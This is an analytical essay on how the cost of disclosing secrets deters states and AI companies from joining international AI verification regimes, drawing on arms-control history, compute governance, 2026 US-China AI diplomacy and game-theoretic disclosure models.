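# When transparency costs deter participation in international AI verification regimes

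## What a verification regime asks for and what it offers

A verification regime lets the parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Members disclose information, such as how many weapons they hold or what a factory produces, and inspectors or officials compare it with what the members promised. Such regimes cover nuclear material, chemical plants and, in a different form, the customers of banks. No international regime covers artificial intelligence (AI), although governments and researchers have begun to discuss one. Any such regime has to deal with parties that would keep the rule but do not want to be inspected, because inspectors would also see other information they want to keep secret. Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in the early 1960s and narrowed their treaty to avoid it.

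### The inspection dispute of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear weapon tests. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections might be needed because seismometers could detect the tremor from an underground test but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, points out that such visits provided both assurance and a chance to spy.

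Both governments had already changed their positions. TIME's *world test ban chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted inspections only to send "NATO spies" into the country. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet side was again talking of two or three. In April the American and British ambassadors offered a total number of inspections, reportedly 30 over seven years, according to a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. That is slightly more than four a year, compared with the Soviet figure of three.

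The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned down the offer. He often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the US official history (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Print Volume VII*). He also objected to having a single administrator run the worldwide detection system, and complained that the American controls would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". On 15 July 1963 he told the American and British negotiators in Moscow that he would permit no inspections at all, according to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*.

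Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from a seismologist, and officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many visits they needed. Science limited the argument but did not settle it. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban made the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how difficult this method would be and the consequences for a state that got caught.

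The negotiators then took underground tests out of the treaty, and the agreement of 25 July 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. But underground testing became routine, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, judges that this helped both superpowers continue developing nuclear weapons.

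It is hard to tell how much fear of spying drove the Soviet refusal, because a government that only wanted to keep testing underground would have given the same reason.

### The terms of the exchange

*Verification* means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. *Disclosure* is anything a party reveals under the regime, whether a report, a record, a sample, or access for an inspector. Some verification needs little disclosure because satellites or seismometers can collect enough evidence from outside. Disputes arise when outside monitoring is not enough.

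Renting a flat involves most of the same elements. A landlord who wants to know whether an applicant can pay the rent asks for three months of bank statements. The statements show that, but they also list payments to a clinic, a political party or a divorce lawyer. These details are *collateral information*, meaning what a check reveals beyond whether the party keeps the rule. The *transparency cost* is the harm the applicant expects from handing over the statements. It is separate from the rent, and an applicant who could easily afford the flat may still walk away because of it.

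When a landlord asks applicants for bank statements, the flat is the *beneficial access*, which is something an actor wants and the other side offers on condition of disclosure. Between states, it may be a nuclear reactor, a shipment of advanced chips or entry to a market. The *outside option* is whatever the actor can get by refusing the terms. If a second landlord nearby asks for no statements, the first will lose applicants, who may include people who would have paid the rent.

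Participation means joining a regime and staying in it, while compliance means keeping its rules. An actor can do one without the other, by joining and then cheating or by following the rules without letting anyone check. A regime could therefore have full compliance among its members while the actors that matter most stay outside. Refusing to join is also weak evidence that an actor intends to break the rules, since cheats and honest parties with secrets both have reasons to refuse.

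### Why computing power is a candidate for checking

*Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation these machines perform. Compute governance means regulating AI through that equipment, by limiting who gets it or monitoring its use.

The idea rests on how developers make large models. A model is a huge collection of numbers. During training, chips process vast quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time to improve the output. The most advanced models require thousands of specialised chips working together, with fast connections, cooling, a large supply of electricity and buildings to hold them. The chips also come from a supply chain with few manufacturers. Daley therefore regards a large training run as a fairly visible industrial event that leaves evidence before the model is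 finished. This early evidence matters because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so an inspector who learns of a forbidden run at that stage is too late to prevent much.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell that others are complying. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they conclude that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need heavy investment in new equipment. Their conclusion is an assessment rather than a demonstration, and Daley regards the idea that compute monitoring could keep secrets safe from a hostile state as conjecture.

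Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so a run below a fixed threshold may eventually produce a model the threshold was meant to catch. A developer might also split one run across several companies or countries. Some newer abilities come from letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers a question, with no new training run. For these reasons, Daley defends compute as a near-term warning sign that a regime would have to revise as the technology changes.

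### What a regime might ask for, and from whom

Daley works through a deliberately demanding example. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and to forbid undeclared ones. National law requires AI laboratories, cloud firms and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. The two countries jointly govern a technical secretariat, which receives specified reports and compares them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggests a breach, the secretariat asks for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets.

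Other designs would draw on different evidence. The main candidates are as follows.

| What a regime might ask for | Who could supply it | What it would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, including sales | Chip makers, cloud firms, states | Whether a party has more computing capacity than it declared |
| Locations of chips and data centres | Data-centre operators, states | Whether chips have gone to an undeclared site |
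| Logs showing when chips ran, how heavily, and how they connected | Cloud firms, operators of large clusters | Whether a run above the threshold took place |
| Workload records, including advance declarations of training runs | AI developers | Whether a declared run matches what the chips did |
| Tests of models | AI developers | Whether a model has a dangerous ability, however much compute went into it |

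Some of this can be done without a visitor. Suitable chips could produce an attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity, its location or the work it has done. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, sorts the possible methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The researchers stress that the methods vary in maturity and that each first needs a governance goal stated as a concrete claim that someone can check. "Our models are safe" does not meet that standard, but "We made no undeclared run above this amount of computation" comes closer.

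Most of the information in the table belongs to companies. States would sign the agreement, but laboratories, cloud firms and chip makers would do much of the disclosing, and each has its own secrets. Participation would therefore depend on decisions by both governments and companies. A government might sign and then meet resistance from its own firms, or it might object to a firm showing its records to foreign inspectors even if the firm is willing.

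In return, each state would get warning of what the other is doing. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap on AI capability but a useful one, because both sides could keep developing AI with less risk of surprise. Companies gain less from warning. To get their cooperation, a regime might have to offer something they can use, such as chips or foreign customers. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access as one penalty for a breach, and that works only on members that have such access.

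### AI diplomacy in late 2026

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to talk about AI risks and had announced some ways to do so, but they had not agreed on any rule with a procedure for checking compliance.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Contacts resumed in 2026, and in September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held an AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

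Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the firmest arrangement so far. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a further dialogue for November (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It is unclear from press coverage whether the November round took place. An incident channel lets one government warn or question the other when something goes wrong, but the published terms do not entitle either government to inspect anything.

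Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is more general. Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the report does not mention a military agreement.

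Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Checking compliance with it would probably be harder than checking a data centre. Harack and colleagues single out mobile AI-enabled devices in weapons as an area where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

The two governments also differ over global AI rules. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

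Britain wants to bring the subject to the G20, the group of large economies, over which it will preside in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It has four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
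- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Openness and independent checks would both require disclosure, but the announcement does not specify what developers would have to reveal, who would see it, or what would happen if they refused. More detail may come from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates advanced models, which plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi also expect to meet there.

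Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, judged in July that mutually binding agreements between the two countries were probably not possible yet. Sheehan prefers exchanges through which each country learns how the other tests its models, and argues that Washington should refuse to loosen export controls on chips in return for Chinese safety measures. That would rule out the most obvious form of beneficial access that the United States can offer. In any case, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It is also uncertain how much Beijing would concede in return for chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced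 chip they can buy under licence, while China builds up its own supply. He also thought that China was probably many years behind.

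## How an actor decides whether to open itself to inspection

A state will join a regime in return for chips, reactors or market access only if these are worth more to it than the harm it expects from inspection. Political scientists have modelled this choice for arms control, and economists have studied a similar one, in which a seller decides whether to show buyers evidence about its goods. Neither group was studying AI companies, but their models show why an actor that follows the rules might still refuse inspection.

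### Two states and a choice about inspectors

Two rivals could save the expense of building weapons by agreeing at the start on the settlement that their weapons would eventually produce, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the obstacle is inspection, because a rival that checks whether a state is arming also learns things that would help it in a conflict. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let the other side inspect it.

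Their model has two states, A and B, which are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence. B might arm itself and A would like to prevent that. They play in rounds:

1. A either takes a costly action against B or offers B a share for that round. The action could be a war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike, as a conflict that ends the game.
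2. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming. The attempt may fail. If it succeeds, everyone knows immediately.
4. At the start of the next round, A may receive a warning that B has tried to arm.

When B is closed, A has to rely on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. When B is open, A can also use inspectors, overflights or B's own reports, so it is more likely to get the warning. But openness may also change how a conflict would go, because inspectors might recruit informants or note where to aim a strike. Coe and Vaynman therefore assume that opening up never improves B's prospects in a conflict and never worsens A's.

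Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or starts a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that B stays closed because openness would leave it weaker in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A already expects. In this model, then, B's decision to stay closed is not evidence of a secret programme.

### When A can manage without inspectors

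In a deal, B promises not to arm, and A makes more generous offers in return. The table lists the quantities that determine whether the deal holds, with simplified notation and illustrative numbers. In the worked example, the disputed benefits are worth 1 per round.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next round counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of the dispute over all rounds | 10 |
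| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt | 0 if B is closed, higher if open |
| N | Value of conflict to B once it has armed | 8.5 |
| C | What B gets if there is no deal | 3 |
| W | Value of conflict to A while B is open | 5 + gτ |
| P | What B gets after A catches it cheating | 3 if closed, 3 − gτ if open |
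| S | Surplus: the total, minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed | 2 |

Leakage, g, measures how much conflict value passes from B to A as B becomes more open. If g is 0.5 and τ is 0.8, for example, inspection shifts 0.4 from B to A.

Suppose first that B stays closed. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 states that a deal is possible if and only if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − P)**

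The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. An attempt lowers B's payoff by k and, with probability λ, raises it one round later by the difference between being armed and being caught. The left-hand side is what B risks. S is the largest reward A can offer B for keeping the deal, because A would abandon the deal if it had to offer more. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since success is visible, or if it fails and A detects it. The bracket is the sum of those two probabilities.

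For any given temptation, there is therefore a minimum chance of detection that deters cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency requirement*. It is higher when B can arm quickly or when arming would greatly change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already has a hundred. Warships are easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons, since a foreign government can count ships from outside.

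### When A needs inspectors

If outside monitoring is too weak, B can raise τ by opening itself to inspection. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for such a deal. One is the inequality above, with τ, P and S taking their values when B is open. If A would respond to cheating by starting a conflict, P is B's conflict value with inspectors in the country, which may be lower than without them.

The other condition is

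**1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by δ gives a form that is easier to read:

**W + [λN + (1 − λ)C − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

Each side will honour the deal only if it gets at least as much as it could by breaking it. A could get W by exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and B could get the amount in brackets by expelling the inspectors and then trying to arm. The deal can therefore hold only if the total is large enough to cover both amounts.

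As B becomes more open, W rises and uses up more of the total. At some point, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. B can foresee this, so it refuses to open that far. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the *security requirement*. An inspected deal is possible only if the minimum openness set by the transparency requirement does not exceed the maximum set by the security requirement.

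### A worked example

In the example, conflict is worth 5 to A and 3 to B before any negotiation. If B arms, these values become 0.5 and 8.5, so A will not wait for B to arm. To keep the peace while B tries to arm, A would need at least 5 and B at least 5.93, a total of 10.93, but only 9.73 would be left after the expected cost of B's attempts. Without a deal, the two sides therefore fight, and A gets 5 and B gets 3.

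A deal without inspectors fails because the temptation on the right-hand side of Proposition 2 is more than twice the left-hand side. With τ at zero, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.54, and the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.27 × 5.5 = 1.385.

If B opens up, the first condition becomes 0.54 + 1.26τ ≥ 1.385 + 0.27gτ, which gives the floor. In the second condition, B's walk-away value is 2.55 + 2.1 − 0.11 = 4.54, so A's conflict value can be at most 5.46. This limits the leak, gτ, to about 0.46, which gives the ceiling.

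| Leakage (g) | Least openness that deters cheating | Most openness B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | At the cut-off |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.46 | No |

The floor rises with leakage because leaks to inspectors weaken the state and give it more to gain from weapons, while the reward it would lose by cheating stays the same. The gap between the floor and the ceiling narrows mostly because the ceiling falls, by half between the second row and the fourth.

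Even in the workable case, with g at 0.5 and openness at 0.8, A needs at least 5.4 of the 10 and B needs at least 4.54, leaving only 0.06 to spare. If a general on either side is slightly optimistic, that side's minimum could rise enough to rule out a deal.

When g is 1, bargaining over the number of visits is pointless. Fewer visits bring τ down towards the ceiling but further below the floor, and more visits do the reverse. If Washington and Moscow were in this position in 1963, a compromise of five inspections a year would have been too few for Washington and too many for Moscow. A method that shows as much about compliance while revealing less about everything else would help. Managed access and the cryptographic methods now under study for AI chips aim to do this.

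Beneficial access can also help if it creates new value. More generous offers from A do not, because they only divide the same 10 differently, and the conditions already allow for the most A can give. But suppose the deal also opens up trade worth 0.5 in total, which both sides lose if the deal collapses. With g at 1, the floor then falls to about 0.54 and the ceiling rises to about 0.96. In this example, an extra 5 per cent of the stakes is enough to make an impossible deal possible with room to spare. Real negotiators would have to find a benefit that ends when the deal does, and a reactor or chip that B has already received would not qualify.

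### Why a deal always exists if inspectors learn nothing else

Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that if monitoring reveals only whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

Suppose B can build a decisive weapon quickly and A can respond only slowly. A faces this danger whether or not it signs an agreement. If monitoring is good enough, A learns of B's attempt as soon as it would have without an agreement, and its response is no slower. Signing then leaves neither side worse off militarily and spares both the expense of arming and the damage of conflict. B has no reason to hide, since inspectors can find only that it is keeping its promise. The monitoring does not have to be perfect, as the first row of the table shows.

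Fear of cheating therefore cannot explain the absence of a deal by itself, because more inspection would remove that fear. An actor must also have a reason to resist inspection, and in this model that reason is leakage.

However, "always" depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that rounds are short, so that a single attempt is unlikely to succeed before A can react. Without that assumption, the result can fail. If the chance of success in the example is 0.5 per round instead of 0.3, the temptation is 2.375, while the most B can lose is 1.8, even if A detects every attempt. An inspector can fix this only by reporting more often. The same applies to a regime for AI training if a developer could finish a forbidden run between two reports.

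How much sensitive information an inspection leaks depends on the rule and the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling the bombs. Production takes place slowly in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, whereas assembly is small and quick, so inspectors might have to search many military bases for it. Coe and Vaynman also compare a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, with a secretive state where the army runs them. Inspectors would learn much more that is new and useful in the secretive state, so its government has more to lose from the same visit. Daley notes that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which suggests that some data centres would resemble the army's sites more than the civilian ones.

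### What a refusal reveals

Other governments will draw conclusions about a state that stays out, and economists have an argument that those governments should assume the worst. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates the argument with students' grades.

Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and students can choose whether to show theirs to employers. If only those with 3.8 or more do so, employers will assume that a student who doesn't has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 is then better off showing their grades. Once they do, the average among the remaining students drops to 2.45, and those above 2.45 show their grades too. This continues until employers assume that anyone who withholds their grades has a 2.0. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If inspection worked the same way,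 every party with a clean record would agree to be inspected, and only the guilty would refuse.

The argument holds only if disclosure has no cost, the evidence is believable, and the audience knows that the party has it. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed what happens when disclosure does have a cost, which may be the work of producing the evidence or, more relevant here, the harm from letting competitors see it.

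Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs c. A party of quality x gets x − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all the silent parties, because the audience will assume it is average for that group. A party of some quality T will find disclosure and silence equally good. Everyone below T stays silent, so their average quality is T/2. Setting T − c equal to T/2 gives T = 2c.

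The share of parties that stay silent is therefore twice the cost of disclosing, c. If c is 0.1, a fifth of all parties stay silent, and their average quality is 0.1. A party of quality 0.2 would get 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by disclosing and the same by staying silent. If c is 0.5 or more, no party discloses.

Suppose only parties below 0.05 are breaking a rule. When c is 0.1, they make up a quarter of the silent group, and the rest are innocent. The audience knows the group's average but cannot tell which members are guilty.

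In this version everyone faces the same cost, so the silent parties are still the worst ones. This may not hold when costs differ, because a party with an excellent record may have the most valuable secrets. Suppose 10 of 100 companies break a rule. All 10 refuse inspection, and so do 18 honest companies whose trade secrets are worth more to them than membership. Of the 28 holdouts, 36 per cent are offenders, compared with 10 per cent of all the companies. Refusal is therefore evidence of guilt, but someone who assumed every holdout was guilty would be wrong about most of them.

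If better protection for secrets persuades half of those 18 to join, just over half of the 19 remaining holdouts are offenders. Reducing the transparency cost therefore brings in more members and makes refusal stronger evidence of an offense. The reverse holds when inspectors become careless with secrets. Offenders may also join if they think inspectors won't catch them, and then refusal is even weaker evidence.

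The more a company knows that outsiders don't, the more it may lose by disclosing it. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) study this relationship in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*. Advanced AI developers fit the pattern well because they know much more about their models than any regulator does, and for the same reason have more to lose from inspection. If this pattern holds, the companies most worth inspecting will be over-represented among those that refuse.

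Some parties may stay silent even when disclosure is free. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Smith also presents, some parties have no evidence to show and cannot prove that they have none, so parties with bad news can hide among them. If one party in five lacks evidence and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, parties that do have evidence stay silent when their quality is below about 0.31. A cloud company that never kept usage logs would lack evidence in this way, as would a state that does not know how many advanced chips are in its territory. Helping such members keep records would make it harder for others to hide bad news.

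### States that want others to be unsure

In the cases discussed so far, honest parties refuse inspection because it would also reveal something the inspector isn't checking. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, describe a case in which a party wants to hide the very thing the inspector is trying to find out.

In one model, a big power may attack a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons. Some leaders of the big power would always attack, some never would, and opportunists would attack if they learned that the small power was unarmed. An unarmed state therefore has reason to refuse inspection, because doubt can deter opportunists. An armed state may also refuse, since the big power might take it for the kind of government that would pass weapons to terrorists. The model always has one equilibrium in which the small power never reveals whether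 it is armed and another in which it always does, so full disclosure ("unravelling") need not occur.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspections are cheap and perfectly accurate, and still find that they can do harm. A small power has less need for real weapons when its rivals can't tell whether it has them, so the prospect of inspectors exposing its weakness gives it more reason to arm before they come.

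Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, dispute how often this matters. In their model, the big power can offer payment as well as attack. Ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions and can otherwise lead to arming and war, while inspections usually make peace more likely. A state also doesn't need ambiguity to extract concessions. The big power may pay more when it can inspect, because it runs less risk of paying for nothing, and it might even pay states to join an inspection regime.

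In support of their model, Benson and Wen note that about 190 countries had signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it. The count fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most of those members never tried to build a bomb, so they had little deterrence to lose from inspections. The rule mattered most for the four countries outside the treaty, all of which are widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

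Whether a state opens itself to inspection depends on what the inspecting side can offer and whether the state believes the offer. Payment makes inspection attractive to a state that trusts the payer not to attack after learning whether it is armed. An unarmed state that expects an attack would be unwise to accept, because the payer's uncertainty is its only protection.

### Where the models stop fitting

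In Coe and Vaynman's model, the danger to state B comes from the inspecting side, which may use what it learns against B. An AI company might have nothing to fear from its inspectors and still worry that its training methods will reach a competitor. A neutral inspectorate would not remove that worry unless it could also keep its files secure. However, a company can sign a confidentiality contract and sue if someone breaks it. States have no comparable court, so the trade-off may be milder for some companies than for a government.

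Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold good news. Smith's lecture distinguishes good news that discourages rivals from good news that attracts them. A manufacturer that has cut its costs may want to announce it so that competitors expand less, but one that has found a large new market would prefer to keep quiet. Alfred Wagenhofer showed in 1990 that when favourable news can provoke a damaging response from an outsider, companies may disclose only middling results. The best and worst performers then both stay silent, so an observer who takes silence as a sign of guilt will misjudge the best ones.

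Coe and Vaynman also leave out the running cost of monitoring, which they consider negligible beside the cost of arms and war. That is reasonable for a superpower, but a small cloud company might leave the market to avoid hiring staff to keep records, even if it has no secrets to protect. If a government has signed on a company's behalf, a reluctant company will resist in other ways, such as lobbying for exemptions or moving equipment abroad.

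In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to let both states arm and both inspect. Even if each side learns as much as it reveals, their exposure need not cancel out, because one side can end inspections first and then act while the other is still open. With three or more members, B's disclosures also reach states that never made B an offer and may have their own disputes with it. An AI regime would need many members because, as Daley points out, chips and cloud services are spread across countries other than the two main rivals. Each country would compare membership with what it could get outside, which depends on who else has joined. A country that stays out and offers unmonitored computing power improves the outside option of every company inside the regime. Neither the original model nor the extension includes such a country.

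The models are least reliable for a leader that expects its lead to last. Daley argues that rival states both want advance warning of each other's training runs only while neither is sure that a temporary lead will become permanent. A state confident of staying ahead gains nothing from a system that warns its rival.

The example gives some idea of how sensitive a deal is to this belief. If the value of conflict to an armed B rises from 8.5 to 9.5, so that B would take nearly everything, and all else stays the same, the highest leakage at which a deal can survive falls from about 0.60 to about 0.18. With g at 0.5, the deal that worked before would now need a detection chance of 0.99 but could tolerate at most 0.32.

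Even this probably understates the problem, because Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know what a conflict would be worth to each of them, and that A can compensate B with a larger share of the disputed benefits. If the United States and China each believed that they would win the race, their minimum demands could add up to more than there is to divide. A leader might also think that lasting superiority in AI is worth more than anything its rival could offer. Better inspection methods would not change either belief.

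## What inspectors learn besides compliance

Better inspection methods matter most when the obstacle is leakage. Coe and Vaynman treat leakage as a single quantity, but parties have objected to inspection because of several harms, and letting inspectors see less reduces only some of them.

| Transparency cost | How disclosure causes harm | Would hiding data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting information | An adversary learns where to strike, whom to recruit or how a leader's guards work | Often, but visitors still learn where the inspected site is |
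| Exposed weakness | Rivals or allies discover that an actor is weaker than they believed | Partly, if inspectors report that stocks are under a limit without saying how far under |
| Stolen commercial secrets | A competitor copies a design or a process | Often, if inspectors can check the rule without seeing the design |
| Legal liability | Evidence of a past breach brings penalties | No, because inspectors are looking for breaches |
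| Unequal obligations | An actor accepts checks that its rivals escape | No, because the complaint is about who faces checks |
| Administrative burden | Staff spend time on records, escorts and interrupted work | No, and protecting secrets usually adds to the work |

Secrets are easiest to protect when they are near what inspectors need to see but not part of it. In 1967 West German officials feared that Moscow would use inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear plants, for industrial espionage. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that these officials mentioned no danger to secrets outside the nuclear industry. The officials also saw a benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

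Legal liability is harder to remove. A party that admits an old breach may be penalized for it, so honesty is riskiest for the parties with the most to admit. An amnesty, or a fixed penalty for early admission, would reduce that risk more than covering equipment would. Covering equipment would not resolve complaints about unequal treatment either. In September 2002, Iraq demanded that the UN apply the rules for eliminating Iraqi weapons to Israel as well, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*.

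### Iraq and the UN inspectors

Iraq faced several of these costs at once. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA sent inspectors, and economic sanctions stayed in place while they worked.

At first, Iraq's security forces concealed missiles, uranium-enrichment equipment and technical documents, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion. The inspectors were more thorough than Iraq had expected, and in July 1991 Saddam Hussein had large numbers of undeclared weapons destroyed in secret. Officials did not document the destruction, so Iraq later struggled to show that the weapons were gone. The group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that Iraq lost essentially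 all its capability in 1991, although Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

Iraq nevertheless kept obstructing inspectors for years. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to what inspectors would have learned besides whether Iraq had weapons. The United States was helping opponents of Saddam who were trying to overthrow him. To confirm that he had no weapons, inspectors needed to search his palaces, where they would also learn about his security arrangements. They also needed to question the service that had hidden the weapons programmes, which was the same one that protected Saddam. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq blocked was to a site of this kind.

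The fear had some basis. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers citing sources in the UN Secretary-General's office reported that such information helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. Administration officials blamed Iraq because the same institutions guarded its weapons and its regime. This overlap also meant that Iraq could not open its weapons to inspection without exposing the regime.

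The evidence for a separate operation is weaker. In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and used them to listen to Iraqi commanders. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the reported operation had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, and UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing of it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and insisted that everything it did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew.

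UNSCOM also did its own eavesdropping. Officials told Time that inspectors had carried Israeli scanners in backpacks to pick up the radio and mobile-phone traffic of Iraqi security units. To find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, the inspectors had to listen to the people who might be hiding them. Those people also guarded the president, so verification and spying used the same methods on the same targets. A UN panel later advised UNSCOM to rely on UN employees where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments.

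American analysts mostly overlooked Saddam's fear for his own safety and came to treat Iraqi evasion as proof of hidden weapons. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that inspections had largely disarmed Iraq but had convinced nobody outside the country.

Fear of espionage was probably only part of the reason. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) emphasises that admitting more past violations made it unlikely that sanctions would end, while continued denial also kept them in place. Saddam's control over his officials was also imperfect. According to a Belfer Center notice for a Braut-Hegghammer seminar of the same title, they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Coe and Vaynman reject another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons,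 much like the small power in Baliga and Sjöström's model. They cite later research that found no evidence for it.

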